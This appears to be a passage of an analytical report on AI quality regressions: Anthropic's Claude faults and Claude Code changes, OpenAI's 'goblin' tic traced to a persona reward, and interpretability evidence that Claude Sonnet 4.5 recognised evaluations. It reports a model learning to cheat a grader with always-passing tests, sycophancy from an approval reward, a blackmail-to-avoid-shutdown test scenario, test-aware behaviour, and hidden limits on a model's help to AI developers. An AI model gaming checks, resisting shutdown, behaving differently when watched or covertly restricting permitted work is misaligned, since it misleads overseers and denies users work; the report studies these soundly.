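Before and during a release, Anthropic runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, has engineers try the model, and deploys to a small group first. These checks did not reveal the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a wrong token halfway through a task may leave the final score unchanged. Anthropic also admitted it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. It promised to run evaluations continuously on its production systems, because a test that bypasses the normal routing cannot detect a routing error.

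Anthropic's privacy rules slowed the search for causes because they limit when engineers may read users' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback. The rules protect users, but they can leave an engineer with only a report that Claude "seemed worse today" and no example to reproduce.

The following example shows how hard the early misrouting would have been to see in users' ratings. Its figures are invented except for the two shares of misrouted requests, 0.8% and 16%. Suppose that users dislike 2% of normal answers and 20% of faulty ones. When 0.8% of traffic is faulty, the share of disliked answers rises by

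$$0.008 \times (0.20 - 0.02) = 0.00144$$

or 0.144 percentage points. If the normal rate is 2%, the standard error of a rate measured from $n$ ratings is $\sqrt{0.02 \times 0.98 / n}$. The rise equals three standard errors when

$$n = \frac{9 \times 0.02 \times 0.98}{0.00144^2} \approx 85{,}000$$

With 16% of traffic faulty, the rise is 2.88 points and the same formula gives about 210 ratings. The faulty share is 20 times larger, and the number of ratings needed is 400 times smaller because it is inversely proportional to the square of the rise.

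A company with millions of users can collect 85,000 ratings, but the formula assumes that the normal rate stays at exactly 2%. Suppose the rate drifts by 0.2 points from day to day, perhaps because people do different work at weekends. A rise of 2.88 points would still be obvious, but a rise of 0.144 points is smaller than the drift and would stay hidden at any sample size. With more ratings, the company would know each day's rate more precisely, but not why it differs from the next day's.

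Anthropic could not distinguish the early August reports of declining answers from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August, when complaints had become more frequent and persistent. Complaints spiked on 29 August, but staff did not immediately connect them with a traffic change that had looked routine.

Comparing groups of servers on the same day would have removed the drift. With the invented rates, about 45 ratings of misrouted answers would have been enough to tell 20% from 2%. With 0.8% of answers misrouted, getting those 45 would take about 5,600 ratings. But an analyst is unlikely to sort ratings by server unless they already suspect the servers.

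### What Anthropic told users in 2025

In its first notice, in late August, the company gave one cause for the lower quality of Opus 4.1 between 25 and 28 August: a rollout of its inference stack, the software that runs the models. It said it had rolled this back and was doing the same for Opus 4. Willison, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, thought the notice worth recording because such complaints often turn out to be unfounded. The dates in the notice match the second fault. The notice was accurate about the two Opus models, but Sonnet 4 was still producing corrupted text and nobody had yet found the misrouting.

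Anthropic posted later notices on its status page under the title *Model output quality* (2025). On 9 September it listed two bugs as resolved, including the misrouting, although according to the postmortem the routing fix did not reach all of its own platform until 16 September. It also stated that the other bug, evidently the compiler error, had affected Sonnet 4, but eight days later it wrote in the postmortem only that it believed this "could have" happened. On 12 September it added Opus 3 to the list and, ten minutes later, announced that it had identified the root causes.

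In the 9 September notice, the company also wrote that it never intentionally degrades quality "as a result of demand or other factors". It could say this before it understood the faults because the claim was about its own decisions, not its software. The postmortem supports the claim for 2025, since all three faults were accidents.

### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

In the spring of 2026 the complaints centred on Claude Code, in which Claude reads and edits a programmer's files and runs commands. Anthropic published its explanation, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, on 23 April. The company wrote that it had immediately been able to rule out the API and the software that runs the models, where the 2025 problems had been. This time the causes were in the product built around the models.

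On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default "effort", a setting that controls how much the model reasons, from high to medium. At high effort, the newly released Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. In the company's tests, medium effort had given "slightly lower intelligence with significantly less latency". Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default. The company later called lowering the default "the wrong tradeoff".

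The second change, on 26 March, contained a bug. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation so that Claude can see why it made each edit. Anthropic wanted to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, the code deleted it at every later turn, so Claude had less and less record of why it had done things. Users found Claude forgetful and repetitive.

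The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of software tests, and use by Anthropic's staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce inside the company. One of them changed how the program displays reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and they fixed the bug on 10 April.

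On 16 April, Anthropic launched Opus 4.7 and added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt that limited Claude to 25 words between actions and 100 in a final answer unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, staff removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

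Anthropic does not say how many tasks the 3% drop is based on. When analysts run many evaluations, one score may fall by chance, though a similar fall in two models makes chance a less likely explanation. A drop of that size is also easy to miss. On a test of 500 tasks where a model normally scores 70%, chance could easily produce a fall of three points. Showing that the fall was real at three standard errors would take about 4,200 tasks per run, but Anthropic did not need that much certainty to delete a line it had added four days earlier.

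The repairs also reached users at different times. In the postmortem, Anthropic dated the return to high effort to 7 April and said all three problems were resolved as of 20 April. According to VentureBeat, the change on 7 April covered business customers and people who pay by usage. Individual Pro and Max subscribers who used Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 returned to high effort only with a later version, according to Anthropic's release notes of 22 April. A Max subscriber who stayed on Opus 4.6 and never changed the effort setting therefore spent seven weeks at medium effort, and the other two problems began and ended during that time.

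Users also complained that they were reaching their usage limits sooner, and this too had more than one possible cause. Anthropic believes the bug of 26 March was responsible, because deleting reasoning forced the system to reprocess text it would otherwise have stored. But according to VentureBeat, the company announced on the same day that sessions would use up their allowance faster at peak hours, and it expected about 7% of users to hit limits they would not have hit before. On 6 March it had also shortened the time for which it stored text in some kinds of request, so the effects of these changes cannot be separated by their dates alone.

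### What one group's logs showed

On 2 April, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the AI group of the chip company AMD, filed a long complaint, known as issue 42796, on GitHub, where programmers share code and report bugs. The analysis behind the complaint, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), covers 6,852 Claude Code sessions from 30 January to 1 April. Claude wrote the text from the logs.

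The central measurement, the number of files Claude read per edit, averaged 6.6 until 12 February, 2.8 from then until 7 March, and 2.0 from 8 to 23 March. Over the same periods, the share of edits to files that Claude had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 24.2%, then 33.7%. These counts do not depend on anyone's opinion of the code. Readers can compare the weekly figures with the dates of Anthropic's changes.

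| Week beginning | Files read per edit | Change to Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| 26 January | 21.8 | |
| 2 February | 6.3 | |
| 9 February | 5.2 | Adaptive thinking (9 February) |
| 16 February | 2.8 | |
| 23 February | 3.2 | |
| 2 March | 2.5 | Medium effort (4 March) |
| 9 March | 2.2 | |
| 16 March | 1.7 | |
| 23 March | 2.0 | Reasoning-erasing bug (26 March) |
| 30 March | 1.6 | |

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* correctly notes that the symptoms in the analysis closely match the three causes Anthropic identified, but the dates do not match. By the week of 16 February, more than four fifths of the ratio's fall from 6.6 to 2.0 had already happened. The first change in Anthropic's postmortem came more than two weeks later.

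The analysis also inferred that the cause was Anthropic cutting the amount of reasoning and then hiding the evidence. Between 5 and 12 March, a staged rollout stopped Claude Code from showing users the model's full reasoning. Each block of reasoning still carried a digital signature whose length correlated with the length of the text (0.971 across 7,146 blocks where both were visible). The analysis used the signatures to estimate that the median block had shrunk from about 2,200 characters to 720 by late February. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied that hiding the reasoning changed only the display. The analysis offers no evidence against this, since most of the decline it measured came before the hiding began.

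Several features of the data weaken the comparison between the good and bad weeks. Claude had deleted the January logs that held much of the earlier work, so the baseline is two weeks long. Judging by the published percentages, it contains only about 1,200 edits, compared with roughly 14,000 and 15,000 in the next two periods. The ratio also fell from 21.8 to 6.3 within the "good" period. The work changed too, between February, when one to three sessions ran at once, and March, when ten or more ran across ten projects. New projects with less existing code to read could lower the ratio on their own.

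Some of the other figures are even weaker evidence. For example, a script that searched for phrases Claude used when trying to stop early or avoid responsibility fired 173 times after 8 March and never before. But its author had added each phrase after a specific incident, so the list was bound to fit the later period best.

Another claim in the analysis was that Claude's reasoning now depended on how busy the servers were. The evidence cited was a ratio of 8.8 between the best and worst hours of the day, but the best hour, 1 a.m., contained only 13 blocks of reasoning. Overall, estimated reasoning after 8 March was shorter outside working hours than during them, the opposite of what users who suspected rationing expected.

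### The unexplained weeks before 4 March

On 9 February, Anthropic switched Opus 4.6 to "adaptive thinking", which lets the model decide at each turn how much to reason. That date fits the fall in the logs better than the date of any change in the postmortem. However, Opus 4.6 also arrived in Claude Code that month, and a new model may read fewer files even without adaptive thinking. The analysis compares periods and does not separate the effects of the two changes.

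Cherny provided the best evidence that adaptive thinking was at fault. Posting as bcherny on the forum Hacker News, he reported on five transcripts from a user who had run every session at high effort, so the lowered default could not be to blame. Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, such as a version number, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny wrote that the data pointed to adaptive thinking and that his team was "investigating with the model team", and he suggested a setting that turned the feature off. One user replied that the setting made a huge difference, and another said the results were as poor as before.

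Anthropic's postmortem does not mention adaptive thinking, either as a cause or as something it had ruled out. An engineer's blog post, *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), offers three possible reasons for the omission: the bug that erased reasoning may have produced the same symptoms, the lowered effort may have contributed, or closer investigation may have ruled out adaptive thinking. The bug was active when Cherny wrote, but it deleted reasoning Claude had already done, whereas he described turns on which Claude had done none. Neither the bug nor the lowered effort can explain a fall in mid-February.

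The same post had earlier treated Cherny's comment as its central finding, but after the postmortem its author conceded that the measurements had held up better than the causal explanations. Anthropic began investigating in early March and described its inquiry as covering the past month, so it may not have examined February. Someone would have to run the same tasks on Opus 4.6 with adaptive thinking on and off to settle the matter, and Anthropic has published no such test. The fall in the logs is real, but it remains unknown how much of it came from adaptive thinking, the new model or the changing workload.

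### Denials and how users received them

Anthropic had announced the lower effort setting in a message inside the program and in its release notes of 4 March, which described medium as "the sweet spot between speed and thoroughness". It did not announce the brevity instruction in the same way. The *Changelog* entries for 16 April do not mention it, though they list dozens of items, some as minor as extra blank lines in a display. Users who suspected a change that day had no published date to confirm it.

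In his first reply on GitHub, Cherny thanked Laurenzo for her analysis, disputed its main conclusion, and named adaptive thinking and the effort setting as the likely reasons for what users had noticed. He then closed the issue as completed. He posted his comment about turns without reasoning later that day on a different website, and the GitHub issue stayed closed. One reader asked why he had not also posted the new finding there. Another defended him, saying that the data were new and Anthropic did not yet know that the model was at fault. Both had a point, and a short note on the original issue saying that the question was open again would have satisfied them.

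Other statements were firmer. According to VentureBeat, Cherny replied "This is false" to the charge that Anthropic had secretly weakened Claude Code. On 11 April his colleague Thariq Shihipar wrote that the company does not degrade its models to serve demand and had found no evidence for the strongest claims. The day before, Anthropic had fixed the bug that erased Claude's reasoning. Shihipar may have been responding only to the claims of deliberate weakening, but users waiting to hear whether something was broken learned nothing about the bug from his reply.

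When Axios asked about the complaints for *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026), Anthropic pointed to a post from early March explaining how to change the effort setting. It denied any link to a shortage of computing power or to its forthcoming model Mythos. The article appeared on 16 April, the day Anthropic shipped the brevity instruction. Axios also said users might have grown used to Claude and noticed its flaws more, much as Willison had suggested about GPT-4 in 2023.

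Some of the evidence against Anthropic was poor enough to encourage that view. A widely shared post claimed that Opus 4.6's accuracy on a test called BridgeBench had dropped from 83.3% to 68.3%. VentureBeat reported that the first run used six tasks and the second used 30. On the six shared tasks, the score fell from 87.6% to 85.4%. A company that sees claims like this fail may become too ready to dismiss the others.

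In the postmortem, Anthropic repeated that it never intentionally degrades its models. This had been a clear answer in 2025, but now it depended on what counts as the model. Anthropic had deliberately lowered the default effort, knowing from its own tests that answers would be slightly less intelligent, and a Claude Code user has no reason to care whether the model's parameters or the product's settings changed. The denial was also about motive, while most users wanted to know whether the answers had got worse and when they would improve.

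Nine days before the postmortem, *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported anger at a perceived lack of transparency. After the postmortem appeared, *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reported that some users said the company had "gaslit" them and some had cancelled their subscriptions. One welcomed the postmortem but did not trust that Anthropic had fixed everything. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security company TrustedSec and whose team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code, called the month's wait "crummy". Rajesh Jethwa, chief technology officer of the consultancy Digiterre, made a similar point to LeadDev, noting that about seven weeks had passed since the first change.

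Anthropic rejected the charge that it had not been transparent and told Nolan that it had fully documented the specific technical causes. It also acknowledged that demand had stretched its infrastructure, which sustained the suspicion that its real motive was to save computing power. The public evidence does not settle whether it was. Medium effort makes answers faster, uses less of a customer's allowance and costs the company less to run, so the change alone does not show which of these mattered most.

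Anthropic promised to have more of its staff use the public version of Claude Code, to test every change to the system prompt on a broad set of evaluations, and to gradually release any change that might make Claude less capable. People remained suspicious after these promises. In June 2026, the company apologised for placing hidden limits on what its new model, Claude Fable 5, would do for people developing advanced AI, and made the limits visible. Fortune (2026) mentioned the earlier complaints about Claude Code when it reported this.

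## The word "goblin" in ChatGPT: a number known months before its cause

The complaints about Claude began with a vague sense that its answers had got worse, whereas OpenAI could count the word when ChatGPT started calling things goblins. By the end of 2025 it had a precise figure for the increase, but it found the probable cause only after releasing GPT-5.4 in 2026. The word itself did no harm. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) quotes users who had seen phrases such as "ovens are filthy little goblins".

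### A rise of 175%

Most of what outsiders know comes from OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), posted on 29 April. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. OpenAI found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. It did not find the increases especially alarming.

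A rise of 175% means the word became 2.75 times as common. It could have gone from 4 answers in a million to 11, or from 4 in a hundred to 11, but OpenAI did not publish the actual rates. Antena 3, in *ChatGPT nu mai are voie să vorbească despre goblini, porumbei sau ratoni*, repeated the BBC's caution that such large rises might still involve few answers.

The baseline is also uncertain. In a search of past chats, Ace Linguist's *The Gremlins and Goblins in ChatGPT* (2026) found "gremlin" in November 2024 and "goblin" in March 2025, months before GPT-5.1. OpenAI accepts that the habit may have started earlier. Some uses are ordinary, since people ask ChatGPT about fantasy games. In *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, a review of such habits, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that analysts should compare a model's text with other writing that serves a similar purpose, rather than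 rely on a raw count alone.

### Two thirds of the mentions from one personality

With GPT-5.4, OpenAI and its users noticed a bigger increase, and the company investigated again. At the time, ChatGPT let users choose a personality, each with its own system prompt. Nerdy's prompt told the model to be a "playful and wise AI mentor" and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin".

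To compare Nerdy with everything else, divide each group's share of the mentions by its share of the responses:

$$\frac{0.667/0.025}{0.333/0.975} = \frac{26.7}{0.342} \approx 78$$

On average, a Nerdy response therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as a response from any other setting. Suppose a million responses contained 300 mentions, a figure made up for illustration. Nerdy would account for 200 of them in 25,000 responses, or one in every 125, and the other settings for 100 in 975,000, or one in every 9,750. Even someone using the Nerdy setting might wait a long time to see one, so the ratio of 78 is a poor guide to how often the habit bothered anybody.

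OpenAI knew from the calculation where to look, but not why the goblins were there, because several causes would produce the same concentration. The instructions to use playful language might have drawn out goblins without any fault in training. People who choose a nerdy chatbot may also talk more about fantasy games. OpenAI argued that a general internet fashion would have spread more evenly across personalities, but a model could pick up such a fashion and show it mainly when asked to be playful. Ace Linguist had noticed that the creatures appeared in casual conversation and guessed that they came from posts on Tumblr and Reddit, where people call themselves goblins.

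The remaining third of the mentions came from conversations that did not contain Nerdy's instructions, so the instructions could not directly account for them either. OpenAI does not say how many of these mentions were ordinary uses of the word.

### What the reward favoured

OpenAI suspected that training the model to follow personality instructions was amplifying the habit. During reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to the same task. OpenAI used Codex, its coding tool, to compare the reward scores of answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with those of answers to the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring answers with either word higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

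This added a possible reason the model learned the habit. The audit compared answers to the same task, so a difference in subject could not explain the result, though it might explain the concentration among Nerdy users. But OpenAI did not publish the number of datasets or the size of the advantage. The smallest number of datasets that gives 76.2% is 21, with 16 favouring creatures. If each dataset had been equally likely to go either way, 16 or more would favour creatures about 1.3% of the time. That would be fairly strong evidence if the company had picked out this reward in advance, and weaker evidence if it had searched dozens of rewards for the one that stood out. With hundreds of datasets, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

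The audit also does not show whether the reward favoured the word "goblin" itself or the style of the answers that contained it. Those answers were probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward was supposed to favour playfulness. Someone could test this by replacing the goblin in each answer with another image, leaving the rest alone, and scoring the answer again. If the score stayed the same, the style had earned the reward, not the word. OpenAI reports no such test. Its account also does not explain why the model's playful answers contained goblins in the first place, rather than some other creature or joke.

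### How a habit left its setting

The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, so OpenAI still had to explain why the model also mentioned goblins without them. The company tracked how often the word appeared during training in samples with and without those instructions. As mentions rose in the Nerdy samples, they rose by nearly the same proportion in the others. OpenAI concluded that the evidence "suggests" the wider use of the word came from the Nerdy training.

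A parallel relative rise is consistent with the earlier concentration of goblins in the Nerdy setting. If the rate doubles in both groups, Nerdy still has 78 times as many goblins per response as the other settings. The parallel rise is weaker evidence about the cause, because anything else in the same training run that encouraged creature words generally would also have raised both rates.

The figures from live use are harder to fit to this account. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* gives OpenAI's comparison of GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.2. Mentions rose by 3,881% in Nerdy, 737% in Quirky, 265% in Friendly and 64% in the default personality, and fell in Efficient and Professional. Nerdy's figure was therefore about 40 times its earlier level and the default's 1.64 times, which are not nearly equal proportions. Both sets of figures can be right, since live users' prompts differ from those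 used in training and the versions differed in more than one stage of training. But OpenAI does not reconcile them, so although the parallel rise shows that the habit could spread during training, it is unclear how much of the default personality's increase came that way.

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled experiment, prompted by this case, on two small open models. The researchers trained separate copies under 15 different system prompts, using example answers that always contained "goblin", and then counted the word under other prompts. A Llama model trained under "You are a helpful assistant" used the word in 60.1% of answers under that prompt and 50.5% under the others, a gap of 9.6 percentage points. With training under a prompt called Playful Mentor, which sounds close to Nerdy, the gap in one test was 61.9 points, meaning the habit was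 much more confined to the prompt used in training.

This complicates OpenAI's account, because a distinctive personality should have contained the goblins fairly well. Another result suggests how they could have spread to other personalities. Zhao and colleagues first trained a model on goblin answers with no system prompt, then trained it again under a particular one. The average gap fell from 63.5 points to 4.8. Part of that fall is unsurprising, since the first round had already taught the model to use the word under every prompt, but they report that the second round then raised its use about equally under every prompt. So if creature words had already entered ChatGPT's general training, more of them in the Nerdy training could have affected every personality. The sizes of these effects do not carry over to ChatGPT, because its reward only favoured the word, whereas Zhao's models copied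 answers that always contained it.

### From one model's answers to the next model's lessons

OpenAI describes a feedback loop that could have put creature words into general training. The Nerdy reward gives higher scores to playful answers, some of which mention goblins, so the model writes about goblins more often. Developers then reuse some of the model's answers in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to copy examples. These examples can affect the model even without the Nerdy instructions or reward.

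Some invented figures show how a slight preference can grow. Suppose that one answer in 1,000 mentions a goblin, and that such an answer is 1.5 times as likely as any other to become a training example. If the next model copies its examples faithfully, its rate will be about 1.5 in 1,000, and after $n$ rounds the rate will be

$$r_n \approx r_0 \times 1.5^n$$

After five rounds, the rate is 7.6 times the original. If developers then remove the reward, the rate stops growing but stays at that level because the examples are still in the training data. To bring it down, they also have to remove those examples.

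When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found "many" examples containing goblins and gremlins. It also classed raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate. This shows that the material for the loop existed. OpenAI does not say what share of the examples contained these words, or how many came from models trained with the Nerdy reward.

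GPT-5.5 is better evidence. It never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. The increase couldn't have come from the Nerdy instructions or the people who chose them, so it probably came from something in the model's training. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. Staff noticed the mentions as soon as they tried the model in Codex, and the company added an instruction never to mention the creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant".

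The delay after November therefore mattered. OpenAI was right that a few more goblins did no damage, but it had considered only the harm from the word itself, and an unexplained change in training could also affect the next model. Counting uses of "goblin" separately for each personality would have been an easy next step if OpenAI's logs recorded that setting, and it might have led the company to the reward before GPT-5.5 began training.

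### The experiment OpenAI did not report

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and use of the word "goblin" then dropped in GPT-5.4 Thinking, the version that reasons before it answers. Removing Nerdy responses from the mix would alone cut the word's use by about two thirds, even if the model did not change. The drop therefore confirms that most of the goblins came from the Nerdy setting, but it gives no evidence about the reward's role.

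As with the April 2025 update, OpenAI doesn't report retraining the model with only the suspect reward removed. For later models, it both removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, so if those models hardly mention goblins, nobody will know which change was responsible. Four short training runs, one for each combination of the two changes, would separate their effects. Starting from a partly trained model or using a smaller one would cost much less than training GPT-5.5 again.

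The evidence linking the reward to the habit is correlational, but different kinds of correlation support the same conclusion. A rival account would have to explain why the reward favoured the words, why they became more common during training without the Nerdy instructions, and why GPT-5.5 had the habit too. OpenAI is probably right that the reward amplified the word's use. How much the reward contributed, compared with older habits from internet text, is unknown.

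People outside OpenAI had even less evidence. In *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, posted shortly before OpenAI's explanation, a LessWrong user describes spending about an hour trying to get the GPT-5 models to mention goblins. GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" all ten times it was asked for a creature beginning with G, and it never mentioned goblins when asked ten times what it would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure. The user took this as evidence against training on feedback as the cause of the habit.

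That was too much to conclude from so few answers. If one answer in 100 contained the word, a sample of ten would miss it 90% of the time, and a one-word reply leaves no room for a metaphor. The same post reproduces several guesses about the cause, including one from the blogger Scott Alexander that a couple of human raters especially liked goblin imagery. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* also cites Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), which had plotted creature words in its own traffic and found the increase. Arena had far more conversations and no instruction suppressing mentions of creatures.

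### What the public heard

OpenAI announced the end of Nerdy in a release note, copied on the site devicebase. It gave simpler options and better responses as the reasons and did not mention creatures. OpenAI does not say when it identified the reward, so the note may have been complete as far as anyone knew at the time.

According to Mother Jones, Wired reported the instruction in Codex on Tuesday 28 April, and Sam Altman joked the same day that GPT-6 would have "extra goblins". OpenAI published its public explanation on Wednesday. Before then, some people suspected a publicity stunt, which an OpenAI researcher denied, as Antena 3 reported. A sentence beside the instruction saying that the model overused these words would have removed most of the mystery.

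Journalists then reported the same figures with very different emphasis. Kerns (2026), in *OpenAI explains why ChatGPT was obsessed with goblins for a while*, accurately reported that Nerdy accounted for one in 40 responses and two thirds of the mentions, under the subtitle "Seems fine." The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* treated the episode as a sign of a deeper problem in AI training, and reported that Nerdy "drove" 66.7% of the mentions and that a feedback loop spread the habit. OpenAI had reported where the mentions occurred and had written that the evidence "suggests" the habit spread. Readers of The Decoder's article would come away more certain of the cause than OpenAI was.

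### A harmless word and a mechanism that could carry something worse

*The goblins are the paperclips*, an essay on LessWrong, makes the largest claim. Its title refers to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that makes paperclips until it has used up everything else. The essay argues that the goblins confirm part of the mechanism in a commercial model: a narrow reward favours a shortcut, and the shortcut spreads to situations the reward was never meant to cover, with no need for scheming or superhuman intelligence. It adds that people noticed only because the symptom was a single, searchable noun, and that similar effects on how a model uses tools or expresses confidence would be much harder to spot.

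The essay makes a good point about detection, since OpenAI's audit sorted answers by whether they contained two particular words and could not have found a habit that nobody had named. But the essay calls the mechanism "confirmed" when OpenAI never tested it by retraining, and says that such leakage is "probably much higher" than the known cases without any data on how often it happens. It describes the fix as asking the model nicely, which is true of Codex but leaves out the changes to training. A preference for one metaphor is also very different from a machine seizing resources, as the author partly concedes.

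There is better evidence that harmful habits can spread in a similar way. Zhao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small model on programming problems with a deliberately weak grader, which the model could fool by writing its own test that always passed. The model learned to cheat on 49.8% of problems under the training prompt, and it cheated on 53.6% under a prompt that expressly forbade cheating. The spread is not inevitable, since penalising the model for departing from its original default behaviour cut cheating to 0.2% or less under every prompt and kept most of the gain in accuracy.

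Wu and colleagues describe an experiment in which Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained five models to sound warmer. The warmer models' error rates on consequential tasks were 10 to 30 percentage points higher, but their scores on standard benchmarks held up. Although the experiment does not show a habit spreading from one setting to another, it does show that changing a model's manner can change the substance of its answers in ways the usual tests miss. OpenAI had seen a similar problem in April 2025, when a reward based on users' approval probably helped make GPT-4o sycophantic.

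A manager reading the figure of 175% in November 2025 also needed to know that the goblins were harmless, and that OpenAI did not know what had changed in training or whether the same change had affected anything else. A short note could have explained this: "Use of 'goblin' has nearly tripled since GPT-5.1. The word does no harm. We have not found the cause, so we cannot yet rule out other effects." By April 2026 OpenAI could have replaced the last sentence with "A reward for one personality probably amplified it. We have not confirmed this by retraining." Both versions give a reason to pay for the next experiment without presenting the word itself as a danger.

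## Readings from inside the model: Claude's test awareness and OpenAI's persona features

When OpenAI searched ChatGPT's answers for goblins, it could count only the words it had thought to look for. Researchers can also measure a model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer, and may find changes that nobody has noticed in the text. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each published a detailed investigation of this kind. Anthropic studied signs that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised when it was being tested. OpenAI studied why a model trained on bad advice in one narrow subject gave malicious answers in others.

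### How researchers make a reading

For every token it processes, each layer of a model produces a long list of numbers. A feature is a direction in the space of such lists, and researchers write it as another list of the same length. To measure how strongly the feature is present, they multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results:

$$s = \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{h} = v_1h_1 + v_2h_2 + \dots + v_nh_n$$

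Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the list of activations, $\mathbf{v}$ is the feature and $s$ is the score. Large models have thousands of activations per token, but this example uses three. If the activations are (2, −1, 3) and the feature is (0.6, 0, 0.8), the score is 0.6 × 2 + 0 × (−1) + 0.8 × 3 = 3.6. If the second activation jumped from −1 to 50, the score would still be 3.6, because the feature gives that activation no weight. Activations inside the model can therefore change while the score stays the same.

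Researchers who know which concept they want can find a direction for it by comparing examples. They can train a probe on labelled texts, or simply subtract the activations for "The following is a real scenario" from those for "The following is a fictional scenario". A sparse autoencoder finds directions without being told what to look for. It is a separate network that learns a large collection of directions and has to rebuild each list of activations from only a few of them:

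$$\mathbf{h} \approx \mathbf{b} + f_1\mathbf{d}_1 + f_2\mathbf{d}_2 + \dots$$

Each $\mathbf{d}_i$ is a direction, $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant, and most of the $f_i$ are zero for any given token. The value of $f_i$ is the reading for feature $i$. Because the autoencoder can use only a few features at a time, each tends to be active on texts that have something in common.

The autoencoder gives each feature a number but no name. To label a feature, a person or another language model looks at the passages where it is most active, and often at the words it makes the model more likely to write. The label describes these strongest examples, but the feature may also be active, more weakly, on many texts that the label does not fit.

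### What a higher score can mean

Suppose a feature labelled "fraud" is more active in a new version of a model. The new version may be using the concept more, or users may be sending it more texts about fraud. The label may be wrong, and the feature may respond to business jargon instead. Or further training may have shifted the activations so that the old direction no longer measures the same thing. In the three-number example, if training raised the first activation by 1 for every text, the score would rise by 0.6 even for a cake recipe.

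| Possible explanations | A test that separates them |
|---|---|
| More use of the concept, or different inputs | Run both versions on the same texts. Different inputs cannot raise the score here. |
| More use of the concept, or a drifted direction | Include texts that plainly lack the concept. Drift can raise their scores too. |
| More use of the concept, or a wrong label | Write texts that separate the concept from its lookalikes, such as a fraud described without business jargon. |
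| Different inputs, or a drifted direction | Run both versions on the same texts. The scores differ only if the direction has drifted. |
| Different inputs, or a wrong label | Read the new inputs that score highest and check whether they contain the concept. |
| A drifted direction, or a wrong label | Check the label on the old version. A wrong label fails there as well. |

A score can pass all these tests even if the feature it measures has no effect on what the model does. To test for an effect, researchers steer the model by adding or subtracting a multiple of the feature. Any large enough change may disrupt a model, so they also need to make changes of the same size in random directions for comparison.

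### Signs that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised tests

Developers test how a model behaves under temptation by placing it in invented situations. In one Anthropic test, the model works for a fictional company and learns that it could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an executive. If a model behaves well only because it recognises the test, the result may not predict what it will do in real use.

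Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, published in autumn 2025, describes several signs of this problem. Another model, acting as an automated auditor, held hundreds of conversations with Sonnet 4.5, inventing the scenarios and playing the people in them. In about 13% of these conversations, Sonnet 4.5 refused or objected because it suspected a test or trick. When a simulated user kept reversing his political opinions, for example, it replied that real people do not change their minds that way. Anthropic had already filtered out some of the least realistic scenarios, and without the filter the auditor's scores for test awareness were about 25% higher.

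The UK's AI Security Institute tested an early version of the model and found that it commented on being in an evaluation, without being asked, 16.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% and 1.6% for the earlier models Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1. When asked whether a situation was a test or real use, however, it did about as well as its predecessors. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that evaluates models, found clear references to testing in 58% of cases, compared with 22% for Opus 4.1. Apollo could not rule out that this awareness partly explained why the model deceived so rarely in its tests.

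These percentages come from different sets of artificial scenarios, and the institute warned that its own figures do not indicate how often the behaviour occurs in normal use. The comparison between models is more informative, and the rise was too large to dismiss. Anthropic did not fully know the cause, but expected the behaviour to be related to an expansion of its harmlessness training, which had come to cover situations similar to some in the tests. The system card does not report a training run without the added material, which would have tested this explanation.

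### What changed inside the model

Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a middle layer of the model and compared the final model with an early version from the later stages of training. On Anthropic's tests for misbehaviour, several features related to fakery and fiction were among the ten that had increased most. "Fake or suspicious content" increased most on two of the test sets, and "Machine-generated text" on another. A feature labelled "Rationalism and AI safety", which is active on discussions of AI risk, also increased.

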